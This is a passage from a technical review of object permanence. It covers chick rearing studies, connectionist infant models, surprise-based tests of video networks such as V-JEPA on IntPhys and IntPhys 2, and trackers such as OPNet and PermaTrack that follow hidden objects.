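A simpler possibility is that the chick follows the object. It begins each trial beside the object, walks along as the object moves, and ends up at the right screen when the object disappears. Both groups in the second experiment would then behave alike, and their preference would fade with time, as it did. The trials with a moving screen count against this explanation, unless chicks follow whatever moved last. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed a relevant experiment in which the imprinted object goes behind one screen, and then a different object comes out from behind the same screen and goes behind the other. The commenter predicted that the second object would draw chicks towards the second screen. If it did, movement would be guiding at least part of their search.

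Prasad and colleagues also found that chicks failed to develop object permanence when the object they grew up with visibly jumped from place to place. This is hard to explain if the expectation is complete at hatching. Wood and colleagues accept the result and conclude that visible breaks in an object's path disrupt permanence while hidden ones do not. But the result also means that their own chicks' four days of experience may have mattered, because the object in the first experiment always moved smoothly while in view.

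Smooth motion might create the expectation, or jumping might damage one that already exists. Alternatively, a chick raised with a jumping object might never learn to recognise it properly and so have nothing definite to search for. Testing chicks raised with an object that never moved would help separate these explanations.

### Networks raised like chicks

The same laboratory, led by Justin Wood at Indiana University, has trained artificial systems on the visual experience of its chicks. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), researchers put simulated agents into virtual copies of the rearing chambers. The agents learned by trial and error, using internally generated rewards. They developed a visual preference that resembled imprinting but were far worse than chicks at recognising objects.

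Transformers came closer. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood trained them on the view available to a chick raised with a single object, and the networks learned to recognise the object. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* reports on transformers trained to give similar descriptions to images that occurred close together in time. When these transformers and chicks both learned from line drawings, they succeeded and failed at the same tasks.

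These comparisons concern recognition, not permanence.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested part of the proposal about retinal waves. They trained small transformers, with four to six layers, on up to 160,000 simulated images of the waves in a chick's retina. Training made the network's representations of images within the same 300 milliseconds more similar to each other and less similar to its representations of other images. The early layers became sensitive to the direction of edges. Later layers responded to larger areas of the image and began to group objects by shape instead of colour. Newborn visual systems have all three properties. The networks developed none of them when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

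The retinal waves therefore contain enough structure to organise a visual system without detailed instructions from genes. They may not contain enough for object permanence, which Pandey and colleagues did not test. Their network could not have passed such a test anyway, because it takes in one image at a time. A much more direct test would be to train a network with a memory on the waves and then put it through both chick experiments.

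### A network that learned to expect reappearance

In the 1990s, psychologists built networks with a memory to explain why infants look longer at impossible events months before they search for hidden objects. They called this approach connectionism because these networks store information in the strengths of the connections between their units.

In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) first taught seven-month-old infants to pull a towel or push a button to bring a distant toy within reach. They then placed a clear or an opaque screen in front of the toy, and on half the trials there was no toy. In a third version, they taught infants to push the button without using toys, so that the infants would not learn to push it only for a toy they could see. Each version had 12 infants. The table shows the average number of times, out of seven, that infants performed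 the action.

| Task | Clear screen, toy | Clear screen, no toy | Opaque screen, toy | Opaque screen, no toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 5.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Button | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Button, taught without toys | 4.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The infants took account of the toy when they could see it and largely ignored it when they could not, although the action was the same. Difficulty with the action therefore cannot fully explain why they fail to search. The evidence is clearest in the third version, where the difference between the screens was significant at p < 0.003. In the first two versions, the difference was only just significant. About four in ten of the participating infants never learned the action well enough to be tested.

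Munakata and colleagues proposed that the memory of a hidden object is a matter of degree and that experience strengthens it. To show how this could happen, they trained a recurrent network on a very simple display in which a barrier moved across, sometimes passed in front of a stationary ball, and moved back. In simplified notation, the network computes

hₜ = f(Exₜ + Rhₜ₋₁)

predicted xₜ₊₁ = f(Phₜ)

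Here x is the display at one moment, h is the activity of 15 internal units, and f converts the total input to each unit into its activity. E, R and P are tables of weights. While the barrier covers the ball, x is the same as if there had never been a ball. The only trace of the ball is in h, and it lasts only if the recurrent weights R pass it on from one step to the next.

At first they do not, and the network is wrong when the barrier moves away and the ball reappears. Training reduces this error by adjusting the weights, including R. The researchers measured the result by taking the strength of the network's prediction of a ball just before it was due to reappear, and subtracting the strength of the same prediction when there had been no ball. This difference grew gradually over 1,000 passes through the training events. At every stage of training, it was smaller when the ball had been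 hidden for seven steps than for three.

The researchers found the reason in the network's internal units. To isolate the pattern that represented the ball, they subtracted the units' activity in an event without a ball from their activity in a matching event with one. After 100 passes, the pattern was clear while the ball was visible but almost vanished once the barrier covered the ball. After 1,000 passes, the pattern for a hidden ball was much more like the pattern for a visible one, though it still faded with time.

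The network's memory also extended to objects left out of its training. In another simulation, the researchers represented each of 35 objects by a different combination of three active units out of seven, and trained the network on 30 of them. It predicted the return of the other five almost as well, because they shared units with the objects used in training.

### Why looking might succeed before reaching

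To connect this to infants, Munakata and colleagues gave the network a second output to represent reaching, while the first represented the expectations that guide looking. Both outputs received input from the same internal units and learned the same predictions, but the reaching output started learning later and learned a tenth as fast. For a time, the looking output responded to hidden balls while the reaching output responded only to visible ones.

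For example, suppose that a visible ball produces an internal signal of 1 and a hidden ball produces a signal of 0.4. An output multiplies the signal by the strength of its connection and responds only if the result is at least 0.3.

| Stage | Looking for a hidden ball | Reaching for a visible ball | Reaching for a hidden ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak memory (0.4) | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
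| Stronger memory (0.8) | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |

When its memory is weak, the network fails only at reaching for the hidden ball. It succeeds once the memory is stronger, even though the connection for reaching has not changed.

The researchers checked this in the network by freezing some of its weights partway through training. When they froze the reaching output and let the memory develop, reaching for hidden balls improved about as much as in an intact network. When they froze the memory and let the reaching output develop, reaching improved less, and long delays continued to impair it.

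The simulation shows that a single, gradually strengthening memory could produce the gap between looking and reaching, but it does not show that infants have such a memory, because the researchers themselves created the delay in reaching. They acknowledged that separate memories for looking and reaching would also fit the data.

Mareschal, Plunkett and Harris (1999), in *A computational and neuropsychological account of object-oriented behaviours in infancy*, instead explained the gap with a divided network. Their model follows a common account of the visual cortex, in which one route processes what an object is and another processes where it is. Predicting where a hidden object will reappear requires only the second route. Reaching for a toy requires both, because the infant also has to know that the hidden object is the toy it wants. On this view, reaching comes later because infants are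 slow to combine the two kinds of information.

Munakata and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this model, arguing that infants' looking depends on more than an object's location. In the experiment with toy rabbits, for example, infants looked longer when a tall rabbit did not appear in a high window, so they must have kept some record of its height. Separate routes may explain why infants can follow an object behind a screen before they can retrieve it, but they do not easily explain why infants look longer at impossible events.

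### The nativist objection

Nativists hold that, from birth or soon after, infants expect hidden objects to still exist, without having to learn this from examples. They explain later failures by weak memory, poor attention or difficulty in planning. Munakata and colleagues replied that this account leaves the actual development unexplained, because it attributes everything that changes with age to those other abilities.

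But the input to their own network already separated the ball from the barrier, which an infant has to do from raw light. They called this a simplification and did not claim that infants are born with this ability. The network was also trained on little except the ball being hidden and reappearing. By the standard applied to modern systems, this is explicit training, even though the network was never given the position of a hidden ball.

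Another problem, raised by the psychologist Gary Marcus, is that such networks may learn patterns specific to their training events rather than a general principle. The barrier in the simulations always moved, for instance, so a network might predict that even a stationary barrier would move. Munakata and colleagues replied that richer experience would correct such errors, and that infants raised with equally narrow experience would make them too. They pointed out that animals raised seeing only horizontal lines respond poorly to vertical ones.

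The chick experiments, carried out decades later, come close to testing that prediction, and their results on permanence go against it. The chicks searched in the right place despite extremely narrow experience, and those in the first experiment grew up without seeing anything reappear from behind a screen. The 1997 network learned to expect a hidden ball only because balls reappeared during training. If the training events had followed the opposite-screen rule, the network would presumably have learned that rule, since it was trained only to reduce prediction error, but the chicks did not learn it. Learning from reappearance is therefore a poor explanation of permanence in chicks. It could still be right for human infants, who develop more slowly and see a great deal before they first search for anything.

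Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2015) take a position between the two. In *Perception of Object Persistence*, they argue that young infants perceive an object as persisting only when several visual cues support it, and that they need fewer cues a few months later. Their account does not require innate knowledge about objects, and it would explain why small changes in an experiment can make the ability seem to appear or vanish.

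Rearing experiments can address these questions because they change what a learner experiences before the test. When a network trained on ordinary video passes a test of object permanence, the result does not show whether it succeeded because it watched things disappear and return, because it watched visible things move smoothly, or because of its design. Researchers can separate these explanations by training new copies without one kind of experience, just as raising chicks without occlusion showed that they did not need to see it. They can also start a network from random weights, which is impossible with animals, because even a chick hatched in total darkness has had weeks of activity in its retina and brain.

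## Surprise tests on networks that predict video

Researchers can give the violation-of-expectation test to a network that predicts what comes next in a video, using prediction error in place of looking time. This makes the test useful for networks trained on ordinary video, which cannot reach for a toy and, in most cases, cannot answer a question about one. Researchers had already tested ADEPT and PLATO, two systems designed around objects, this way. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied the test to V-JEPA, a network with general training.

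### From looking time to a score

The experimenters prepare two videos that match except for one impossible event. In both, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen then falls. The ball is there in the possible video and gone in the impossible one. The network works through each video in short overlapping windows. Each window consists of context frames, which the network receives, followed by target frames, which it has to predict. For a window that starts at frame t,

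surprise(t) = ‖p(f(context)) − g(target)‖

Here f turns the context frames into an internal description, a long list of numbers, and p uses it to predict the description of the target frames. The function g computes the description of the real target frames, and the bars stand for the total absolute difference between the predicted and real descriptions. For a network that predicts pixels, g leaves the frames unchanged.

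In their IntPhys tests, Garrido and colleagues measured surprise over windows of 16 frames, or about two seconds, each starting two frames after the previous one. They averaged the surprise over all the windows of a video or, in some tests, took the largest value. The network gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher surprise, by any margin. Accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, so guessing gives 50%.

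*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the score's underlying assumption that a network whose predictions capture physical principles should be less surprised by plausible videos than by implausible ones. Researchers usually reason in the other direction, inferring from lower surprise that the network knows the principle. That inference is safe only if the two videos don't differ in any other way that affects the prediction error.

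### Why the videos come in fours

An empty floor may be easier to predict than a floor with a ball on it. A network with no memory would then have a lower error whenever a ball was missing at the end of the video, whether or not it should have been there. IntPhys, a benchmark that Ronan Riochet and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with this problem by using four videos per scene. The four videos in a permanence set can combine two beginnings, in which a ball does or does not go behind a screen, with two endings, in which a ball is or is not there. Each ending is possible after one beginning and impossible after the other.

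Let a be the extra error caused by a visible ball at the end, and m the extra error caused by an impossible event. The table shows the error above a common baseline.

| Beginning | Ends with a ball | Ends without a ball | Impossible minus possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ball goes behind the screen | a (possible) | m (impossible) | m − a |
| No ball | a + m (impossible) | 0 (possible) | m + a |

If m is zero, the network gets one pair right and the other wrong, whatever the size of a, so its accuracy is 50%. The average of the two differences is m because the effect of the ending cancels out.

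The design prevents false successes, but it can hide a real effect. If m is 0.1 and a is 0.3, the differences are −0.2 and 0.4, so accuracy is again 50% even though the hidden ball affected the error. A score near chance therefore does not prove that the network retains no information about the ball.

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) describes a case in which prediction error depended more on how the video ended than on whether that ending was possible. In the rendered videos, a sphere fell towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, had a higher average error when the sphere stopped, both above the gap, where stopping is impossible, and on the platform, where it is the only possible outcome. A test that used only the gap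 would have suggested that the network expects unsupported things to fall.

Using four videos does not cancel cues that depend on how a video's beginning and ending are combined. For example, a ball that vanishes in full view causes a sudden change between neighbouring frames, which can be detected with almost no memory. IntPhys includes violations both in view and behind a screen, but only the hidden ones directly test object permanence.

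### V-JEPA on the older tests

V-JEPA learns by latent prediction, which means it predicts its own internal representation of missing video, not the pixels. During training, a program removes large blocks from a clip of up to three seconds. An encoder converts what remains into a representation, and a predictor uses it to estimate the representation of the missing blocks. The target for that estimate comes from a second encoder, which processes the complete clip and whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's.

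This counts as general training because the network received no object labels, its design reserves no place for each object, and nobody made the videos to show objects being hidden. The removed blocks look rather like screens, but where a real screen covers a ball, the training target is the screen, not the ball behind it. Garrido and colleagues found that removing small random patches instead of large blocks lowered IntPhys accuracy by only about five points, so the result does not seem to depend on blocks that resemble screens.

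Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA and other models on three benchmarks. IntPhys consists of simulated scenes, and the public part they used has about 360 videos. GRASP has about 4,000 simulated videos that test ten physical properties, and InfLevel has about 4,000 videos of real objects. They report that V-JEPA's average accuracy was 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Three other models did only slightly better than untrained networks with random weights: VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

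The permanence results below come from a smaller version of V-JEPA, which the researchers trained five times on instructional videos and compared with 20 untrained networks.

| Permanence test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The researchers found no significant gain for solidity or collisions on the same benchmarks, so permanence was among the easier properties for this network.

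The largest version did better still on the private IntPhys test set, which has 3,600 videos for each property. It got 0.28% of the permanence pairs wrong, and 0.56% of those in which the violation happened behind an occluder. The four-video design rules out an explanation based on the ending alone, so the network's prediction error must have depended on what had gone behind the screen. This is good evidence that general training can produce a network whose predictions are still affected by an object that has been hidden for a second or two.

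Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire such expectations without built-in knowledge of objects. Their results support this for short, simple scenes. They also attribute the success to predicting a learned description of the video instead of its pixels. This is less certain, because VideoMAEv2 was trained on different data and the language models had a different task, which was to pick the impossible video from a pair.

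A later paper, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), complicates the comparison with pixel prediction. It tested Cosmos, a video generator that predicts compressed codes and then decodes them into images. Cosmos scored about 85% on IntPhys with the error measured between codes, but at chance with the error measured between decoded pixels. A network can therefore fail a surprise test because of where researchers measure the error, even if its predictions contain the necessary information.

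### How much video and how large a network

Garrido and colleagues also trained V-JEPA on separate parts of its usual training data. Instructional videos, such as cooking lessons, gave the best results, and clips of sports and other activities gave results above chance. Something-Something v2, which contains short clips of people handling objects, gave results near chance, although one of its categories is "Uncovering something".

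Quantity alone does not explain the difference. The instructional collection contains about 15 years of video, but a network trained on a random 0.1% of it, or 128 hours, still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. Something-Something v2 has around 200,000 clips of a few seconds each, which add up to a similar number of hours or more. Training on videos of hands covering and uncovering things is evidently not enough by itself, at least when the clips are that short. The researchers did not establish which feature of the instructional videos made the difference.

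The 128 hours refers to unique video. The researchers kept the total amount of training constant, so the network went through the same material many times, for the equivalent of 30 years of viewing. In another experiment, they kept every instructional video but used only the middle 2% of each one's frames. The network still did well, though not as well as when they reduced the number of videos instead. A network with 115 million weights, small by current standards, scored over 85%.

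### IntPhys 2

The original IntPhys had become too easy to separate good networks from better ones. Bordes and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the V-JEPA study, used a video game engine to build a harder version, IntPhys 2. It has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each. The main set has 1,012 videos, a held-out set with private answers has 344, and the other 60 are for checking the test procedure.

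Every scene involves occlusion, often for longer than in the earlier benchmarks. In the fixed-camera scenes, a rotating cup, a rising cloth or a hot air balloon hides the object. In other scenes, the camera moves behind a wall or turns away, then returns. The scenes also have realistic lighting, shadows and backgrounds.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The last two columns cover the permanence scenes in the main set.

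| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set | Permanence, fixed camera | Permanence, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 67.6 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 51.9 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 64.4 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
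| Humans | – | 96.4 | 92.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

V-JEPA's overall score fell from 98% to 54%. It scored highest on permanence, and the moving camera did not lower that score. V-JEPA 2 scored higher overall but lower on permanence, so a higher total score does not necessarily mean that a model handles hidden objects better.

The rows do not all show results for the same task. The four networks that predict video only had to rank two matched videos, while the language models judged one video at a time. People also rated single videos, but each annotator rated all four versions of a scene, and the researchers took the majority view of three. Both choices probably raised the human score a little, but they cannot account for a gap of about 40 points.

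On the original IntPhys permanence pairs, people were wrong 12.5% of the time, far more often than V-JEPA. Bordes and colleagues attribute people's weak scores to the benchmark's artificial, wall-like occluders. With more natural occlusion, people made almost no mistakes about permanence.

### Scores in 2026

Work published in 2026 has raised the scores of single networks only slightly. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) used four networks that process each frame separately and had never trained on video. They recorded how each network's description changed from frame to frame and treated irregular changes as a sign of an impossible event. The networks scored 58.8% to 61.7% on IntPhys 2, compared with 57.5% for V-JEPA 2. On permanence, they scored 58% to 72%.

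Combining the four networks by majority vote gave 77.5%. Using only the network with the most extreme score for each pair gave 93.3%, which is close to human accuracy. There is reason to be cautious about the 93.3% figure, because if the calculation credited a pair whenever any of the four networks was right, random guessing would score 93.75% (four coin flips include at least one correct answer 15 times in 16). The rule that Internò and colleagues describe is stricter, but for it to reach 93.3%, each network would have to be right almost every time its score was the most extreme of the four, and close to chance the rest of the time.

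Other researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of video networks instead of measuring prediction error. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% on the four properties in IntPhys 2. Video generators did about as well as networks like V-JEPA 2. Hristov and colleagues got 57.9% from V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% from VideoMAEv2.

Overall accuracy for single networks remains around 55% to 62%, with higher figures for some properties. The GEOPHYS comparison includes the multimodal models Qwen-VL, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5, but does not cover newer models. The results above are for the main set, whose answers are public. Researchers can score the held-out set only by submitting their predictions to Meta's leaderboard.

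### Comparing two videos or judging one

Outside a benchmark, an impossible event does not come with a matched possible one. For a network to recognise violations in general, its error on them would have to be high in absolute terms, not just higher than its error on a nearly identical possible video.

V-JEPA's surprise distinguishes impossible videos from possible ones much better when both show the same scene than when they show different scenes. On the IntPhys permanence videos, its average surprise was about 0.008 higher for the impossible video of a pair, but surprise typically varied by about 0.016 among possible videos because some scenes are harder to predict than others.

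Garrido and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen impossible video had lower surprise than a randomly chosen possible one. Guessing gives 50% on this measure too. The table shows the results for permanence violations behind an occluder. Each result uses either the average or the largest surprise, whichever worked better.

| | Error on matched pairs | Error on single videos |
|---|---|---|
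| Largest V-JEPA | 0.56% | 28.1% |
| Smaller V-JEPA | 1.8% | 41.7% |
| Humans | 15% | 30% |

The two versions of V-JEPA are almost equally good at comparing pairs of videos. On single videos, the larger version does as well as people, while the smaller one scores close to chance. The larger version also needed a different summary of its surprise for each task, the average for pairs and the maximum for single videos. The maximum helps with single videos because a brief violation stands out even when the whole video is hard to predict.

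In the falling-sphere experiment, Hristov and colleagues chose a fixed error threshold using 24 scene configurations, but it transferred badly to 256 others. It correctly classified 80.7% of the videos with a gap but only 27.1% of those with a platform. It classified about 69% of all the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the sphere landed normally on the platform.

Language models need a different safeguard, because a model that answers "possible" to every question gets exactly half of the videos right. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) therefore reports the gap between a model's accuracy on possible videos and on impossible ones, which would be 100 percentage points for such a model.

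### Settings, repeated runs and rendering

Researchers must choose how many frames of context the network receives and how far ahead it predicts. On GRASP and InfLevel, Garrido and colleagues used the context length that gave the best result for each property. On IntPhys, they took the lowest surprise over all context lengths for each starting frame, which removes some unhelpful peaks, such as the one when a new object enters the picture. They defended the selection as a way to test whether the network has the necessary information, and V-JEPA still did better than chance with one fixed setting. However, tests on infants have no equivalent to choosing a separate setting for each physical principle.

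The fixed setting that worked well had only two context frames, followed by 14 frames of prediction. Garrido and colleagues hypothesise that it is easier for the network to predict a ball's path for two seconds than to use a ball that disappeared earlier in the context. If they are right, the usual settings favour prediction from the last view of an object over memory of an object already out of sight.

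IntPhys 2 adds another kind of selection. Bordes and colleagues ran most of the systems about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run for each column except the held-out set. This raises the score even for a system that guesses. On the 506 pairs in the main set, the best of 12 independent guessing runs would average about 53.6%, almost the same as V-JEPA's 53.8%. On the fixed-camera permanence column, which has only 52 pairs, it would average about 61%.

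Real runs of the same network are not independent, so these figures overstate the effect. The effect is too small to explain V-JEPA 2's 57.5% on the main set or V-JEPA's 67.6% on the 68 permanence pairs with a moving camera. V-JEPA 2 then got 56.4% in a single run on the held-out set, a score that guessing would match or beat about one time in twenty.

Small visual differences can also affect the result. Bordes and colleagues rendered five simple scenes three times each, with changes people would hardly notice, such as slightly different clouds. Language models often gave different answers to the three versions. V-JEPA's surprise varied less between versions than over the course of the video. Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks could sometimes achieve high accuracy on GRASP from accidental visual cues, so trained networks need to be compared with networks that have random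 weights.

Changes that have nothing to do with physics can also shift the error. Hristov and colleagues took 192 videos of interacting objects and replaced each window with a single repeated frame. V-JEPA 2's average error rose, even though nothing moved. In a separate test on the same videos, changing the colours throughout a window lowered the error.

### What the error leaves open about memory

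A network can have a low error because it predicted the right outcome, or because the outcome was easy to predict anyway. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches of each video where a violation became visible and measured the error only there. In one IntPhys example, three of the four networks had a larger error for the possible event than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest this happened because only the possible video contained a moving object, but they have not tested that explanation.

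They also compared the error at the violation with the error over the whole image, using 150 pairs from the dataset made for PLATO. The result depended on the measure for 28.7% of the pairs. A network can therefore get a pair right because of its error in a part of the image unrelated to the missing object. However, this comparison used an early checkpoint, which was right on fewer than half of the pairs by either measure. By the end of training, the two results differed on only about 11% of the pairs.

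The length of the window limits what such results can show about memory. On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA did best with windows of less than three seconds. Bordes and colleagues point out that windows this short make most scenes impossible to solve, because the object's disappearance is no longer in the network's context when the object should return.

Longer windows did not fix the problem in the one scene the researchers examined closely. They gave V-JEPA a context of almost 200 frames, long enough to include the ball. Its surprise rose when the ball came into view and sped up, but when the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones. Cosmos seemed to fail earlier, at the compression stage. When the researchers decoded its compressed context, the ball sometimes faded while it was still in plain view, which left little information about it for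 later predictions.

Training can also raise a network's IntPhys score without improving its memory as much. The score depends on what happens when an object should be visible again, and a network might judge this correctly by comparing the frames before and after the occlusion, without representing the object while it is hidden.

Internò and colleagues compared one of their image networks with recordings of electrical brain activity from 16 adults, who watched videos of objects going behind a screen. In some, one object went in and two came out, and in others two went in and one came out. Both the brain signal and the network's signal were higher than normal after an extra object emerged and lower after one failed to return. While the objects were hidden, the brain signal stayed high, but the network's signal fell almost to zero. A score based only on the moments after the objects emerged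 would have missed this difference.

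## Networks designed or supervised to follow hidden objects

V-JEPA learned its expectations about hidden objects from ordinary video. To help several earlier systems follow hidden objects, developers labelled the objects' positions, filled the training videos with objects going out of sight, or reserved a place in the system for each object. Most of these systems also output a position for an object while it is hidden, so researchers can compare that position with the true one instead of relying on prediction error.

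The seven systems described here date from 2019 to 2023. More recent work has turned to general video models. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026), which cites all seven systems, examines what information these models retain about a hidden object.

### OPNet and its four cases

Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Object Permanence from Video*, trained a network called OPNet to locate one target object in every frame of a video. The target can be visible, occluded (fully hidden behind something), contained (covered by an object that stays still) or carried (covered by an object that moves). A system has to remember where an occluded target was going, and track the container instead when the target is contained or carried.

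Their videos are based on CATER, a benchmark of 5,500 computer-generated videos, each ten seconds long. Five to ten simple solids move on a plain surface, and cones sometimes cover other objects and carry them. The original task was to say which of 36 squares held a small golden sphere at the end of the video, when the sphere is usually visible. Shamsian and colleagues generated about 14,000 similar videos, recorded the true position of every object in every frame, and called the result LA-CATER. In the test videos, the sphere is visible in 64% of frames, contained in 29%, carried in 4% and occluded in 3%.

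OPNet starts with an ordinary object detector, which gives each object its own row in a table. The row holds four numbers for the box around the object and one for whether the object is visible. If the detector can't find an object, its row is filled with zeros. A recurrent network then reads the table and computes a weight aₖ for each object k. The weights add up to 1, and the network passes on a weighted average of the rows:

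row to follow = Σ aₖ × rowₖ

When a cone covers the sphere, most of the weight should move from the sphere's row to the cone's. A second recurrent network turns the averaged row into a box for the sphere. Because it has its own memory, it can continue the sphere's path after the sphere's row goes blank. OPNet learned which object to weight only from errors in the final box.

They compared OPNet with a programmed rule that follows whichever object is nearest to the sphere's last known position. They also tested a transformer that combined information about all the objects in a frame and passed the result to a recurrent network. The scores below measure overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes as a percentage of the total area they cover.

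| | Visible | Occluded | Contained | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed rule | 90.1 | 47.0 | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| Transformer and recurrent network | 90.8 | 80.4 | 70.7 | 28.3 |
| OPNet without its second recurrent network | 88.1 | 55.3 | 65.2 | 57.6 |
| OPNet | 88.9 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 56.0 |

OPNet was much better than the rule at finding occluded and contained spheres, but no better at finding carried ones. The main reason seems to be that the detector sometimes mistook one object for another. When the researchers replaced the detector's output with the true boxes of the visible objects, OPNet's score on carried spheres rose to 76.4, while the rule's rose only to 59.3.

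Shamsian and colleagues then retrained the networks with labels only for frames in which the sphere was visible. For the other frames, they penalised any change in the predicted box from one frame to the next. OPNet's score on occluded spheres rose slightly, to 81.8, but its score on carried spheres fell by half.

| Overlap for carried spheres | Labels for all frames | Labels for visible frames only |
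|---|---|---|
| Transformer and recurrent network | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| OPNet | 56.0 | 27.5 |

In this experiment, both the labels and OPNet's design were needed. But the penalty trained the networks to treat hidden objects as stationary, which is correct for a contained sphere but not for one being carried. The drop may therefore reflect only that the penalty was a poor substitute for labels of hidden positions, so it doesn't show that a network needs those labels.

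### PermaTrack and labels from a simulator

*Learning to Track with Object Permanence* (Tokmakov, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to street scenes. Its system, PermaTrack, extends CenterTrack, a tracker that compares only two neighbouring frames, by adding a recurrent memory arranged like a map of the image. At each frame, the network updates the map and uses it to estimate where each object is and whether it is visible.

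People cannot reliably label the position of a pedestrian they can't see, so the researchers used synthetic driving videos, for which the simulator provides every object's position. The table compares several choices of what to teach the network about hidden objects, scored by Track AP. A predicted track counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half over the whole video.

| System and training labels | Track AP |
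|---|---|
| CenterTrack | 60.3 |
| PermaTrack, visible objects only | 62.4 |
| PermaTrack, true positions of all hidden objects | 62.2 |
| PermaTrack, true positions of hidden objects it had already seen | 65.9 |
| PermaTrack, estimated positions of hidden objects it had already seen | 67.0 |

Labelling every hidden object did not help, because some had been hidden since the start of the video and the network had no information about them. Labelling an object only after it had been visible for two frames worked better. Even then, the object's true position could be impossible to predict. In one video, a woman walks behind a bus stop and stops there. The researchers got the best result by labelling the position she would have reached at her last observed speed and direction, instead of her true position. These labels were sometimes wrong, but the network could predict them from the earlier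 frames.

PermaTrack's memory accounts for 2.1 points of its advantage over CenterTrack, and the labels for hidden objects account for another 4.6. The labels made almost no difference with fewer than 75 training videos. The score covers only the visible parts of each track, so it measures whether the system recognises an object as the same one when it reappears, but not how accurately the system locates the object while it is hidden.

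PermaTrack also did better than CenterTrack on real video. On the KITTI street-scene benchmark, it scored 70.5, compared with 64.4 for a version of CenterTrack trained on the same synthetic and real videos. On MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrian videos, PermaTrack scored 67.0 for keeping track of people's identities, against 63.2 for CenterTrack, when both used the same detections and no further processing.

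### Learning from where an object reappears

A year later, Tokmakov, Jabri and colleagues (2022), in *Object Permanence Emerges in a Random Walk along Memory*, kept PermaTrack's design but removed the labels for hidden objects. For each object, their method keeps a belief state over the places in the image. From its memory, the network computes a table Aₜ for each pair of neighbouring frames. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an object at place i in frame t will be at place j in the next frame. Multiplying the tables together gives the probabilities for any later frame:

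Xₜ = X₀A₀A₁…Aₜ₋₁

X₀ puts all the probability on the object's first visible position. In each later frame that shows the object, the training error is −log Xₜ(p), where p is the object's true position. Hidden frames add nothing to this error, but their tables are still part of the product.

For example, suppose an object disappears for one frame and could be in either of two places behind a screen. The network gives the left place a probability of 0.6 and the right place 0.4. It also estimates the probability of the object moving from each place to the point where it reappears, giving 0.1 for the left and 0.5 for the right. The total probability of the correct reappearance is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. Training increases this total, mainly by raising the probability of the path through the right place, which contributes 0.20 of it. The network thus learns where the object probably was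 without a label for its position in the hidden frame.

The researchers tested this method on LA-CATER and on a new version with a moving camera, for which they retrained OPNet. The table shows overlap scores for contained and carried spheres.

| | Contained, fixed camera | Carried, fixed camera | Contained, moving camera | Carried, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed rule | 55.4 | 55.9 | 25.4 | 23.3 |
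| OPNet, labels for all frames | 76.8 | 56.0 | 40.0 | 30.8 |
| OPNet, visible frames only | 69.0 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 8.5 |
| Random walk, visible frames only | 82.2 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 51.8 |

The random-walk method was better than OPNet at following contained and carried spheres, even though OPNet was trained with labels for the hidden frames. OPNet did better on occluded spheres when the camera moved, scoring 69.3 to the random-walk method's 62.5. The training method may not explain the whole difference, because the systems also differ in other ways, including that OPNet works from detected boxes and the random-walk method works from the image itself.

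On the synthetic driving videos, which allow a more controlled comparison, the random-walk method scored 72.0 and PermaTrack scored 67.0. Adding the true positions of hidden objects to the random-walk method's training lowered its score slightly, to 71.1. Labels for hidden positions were therefore unnecessary once the training objective connected an object's disappearance with its return. The method also scored 75.7 on KITTI, about five points more than PermaTrack.

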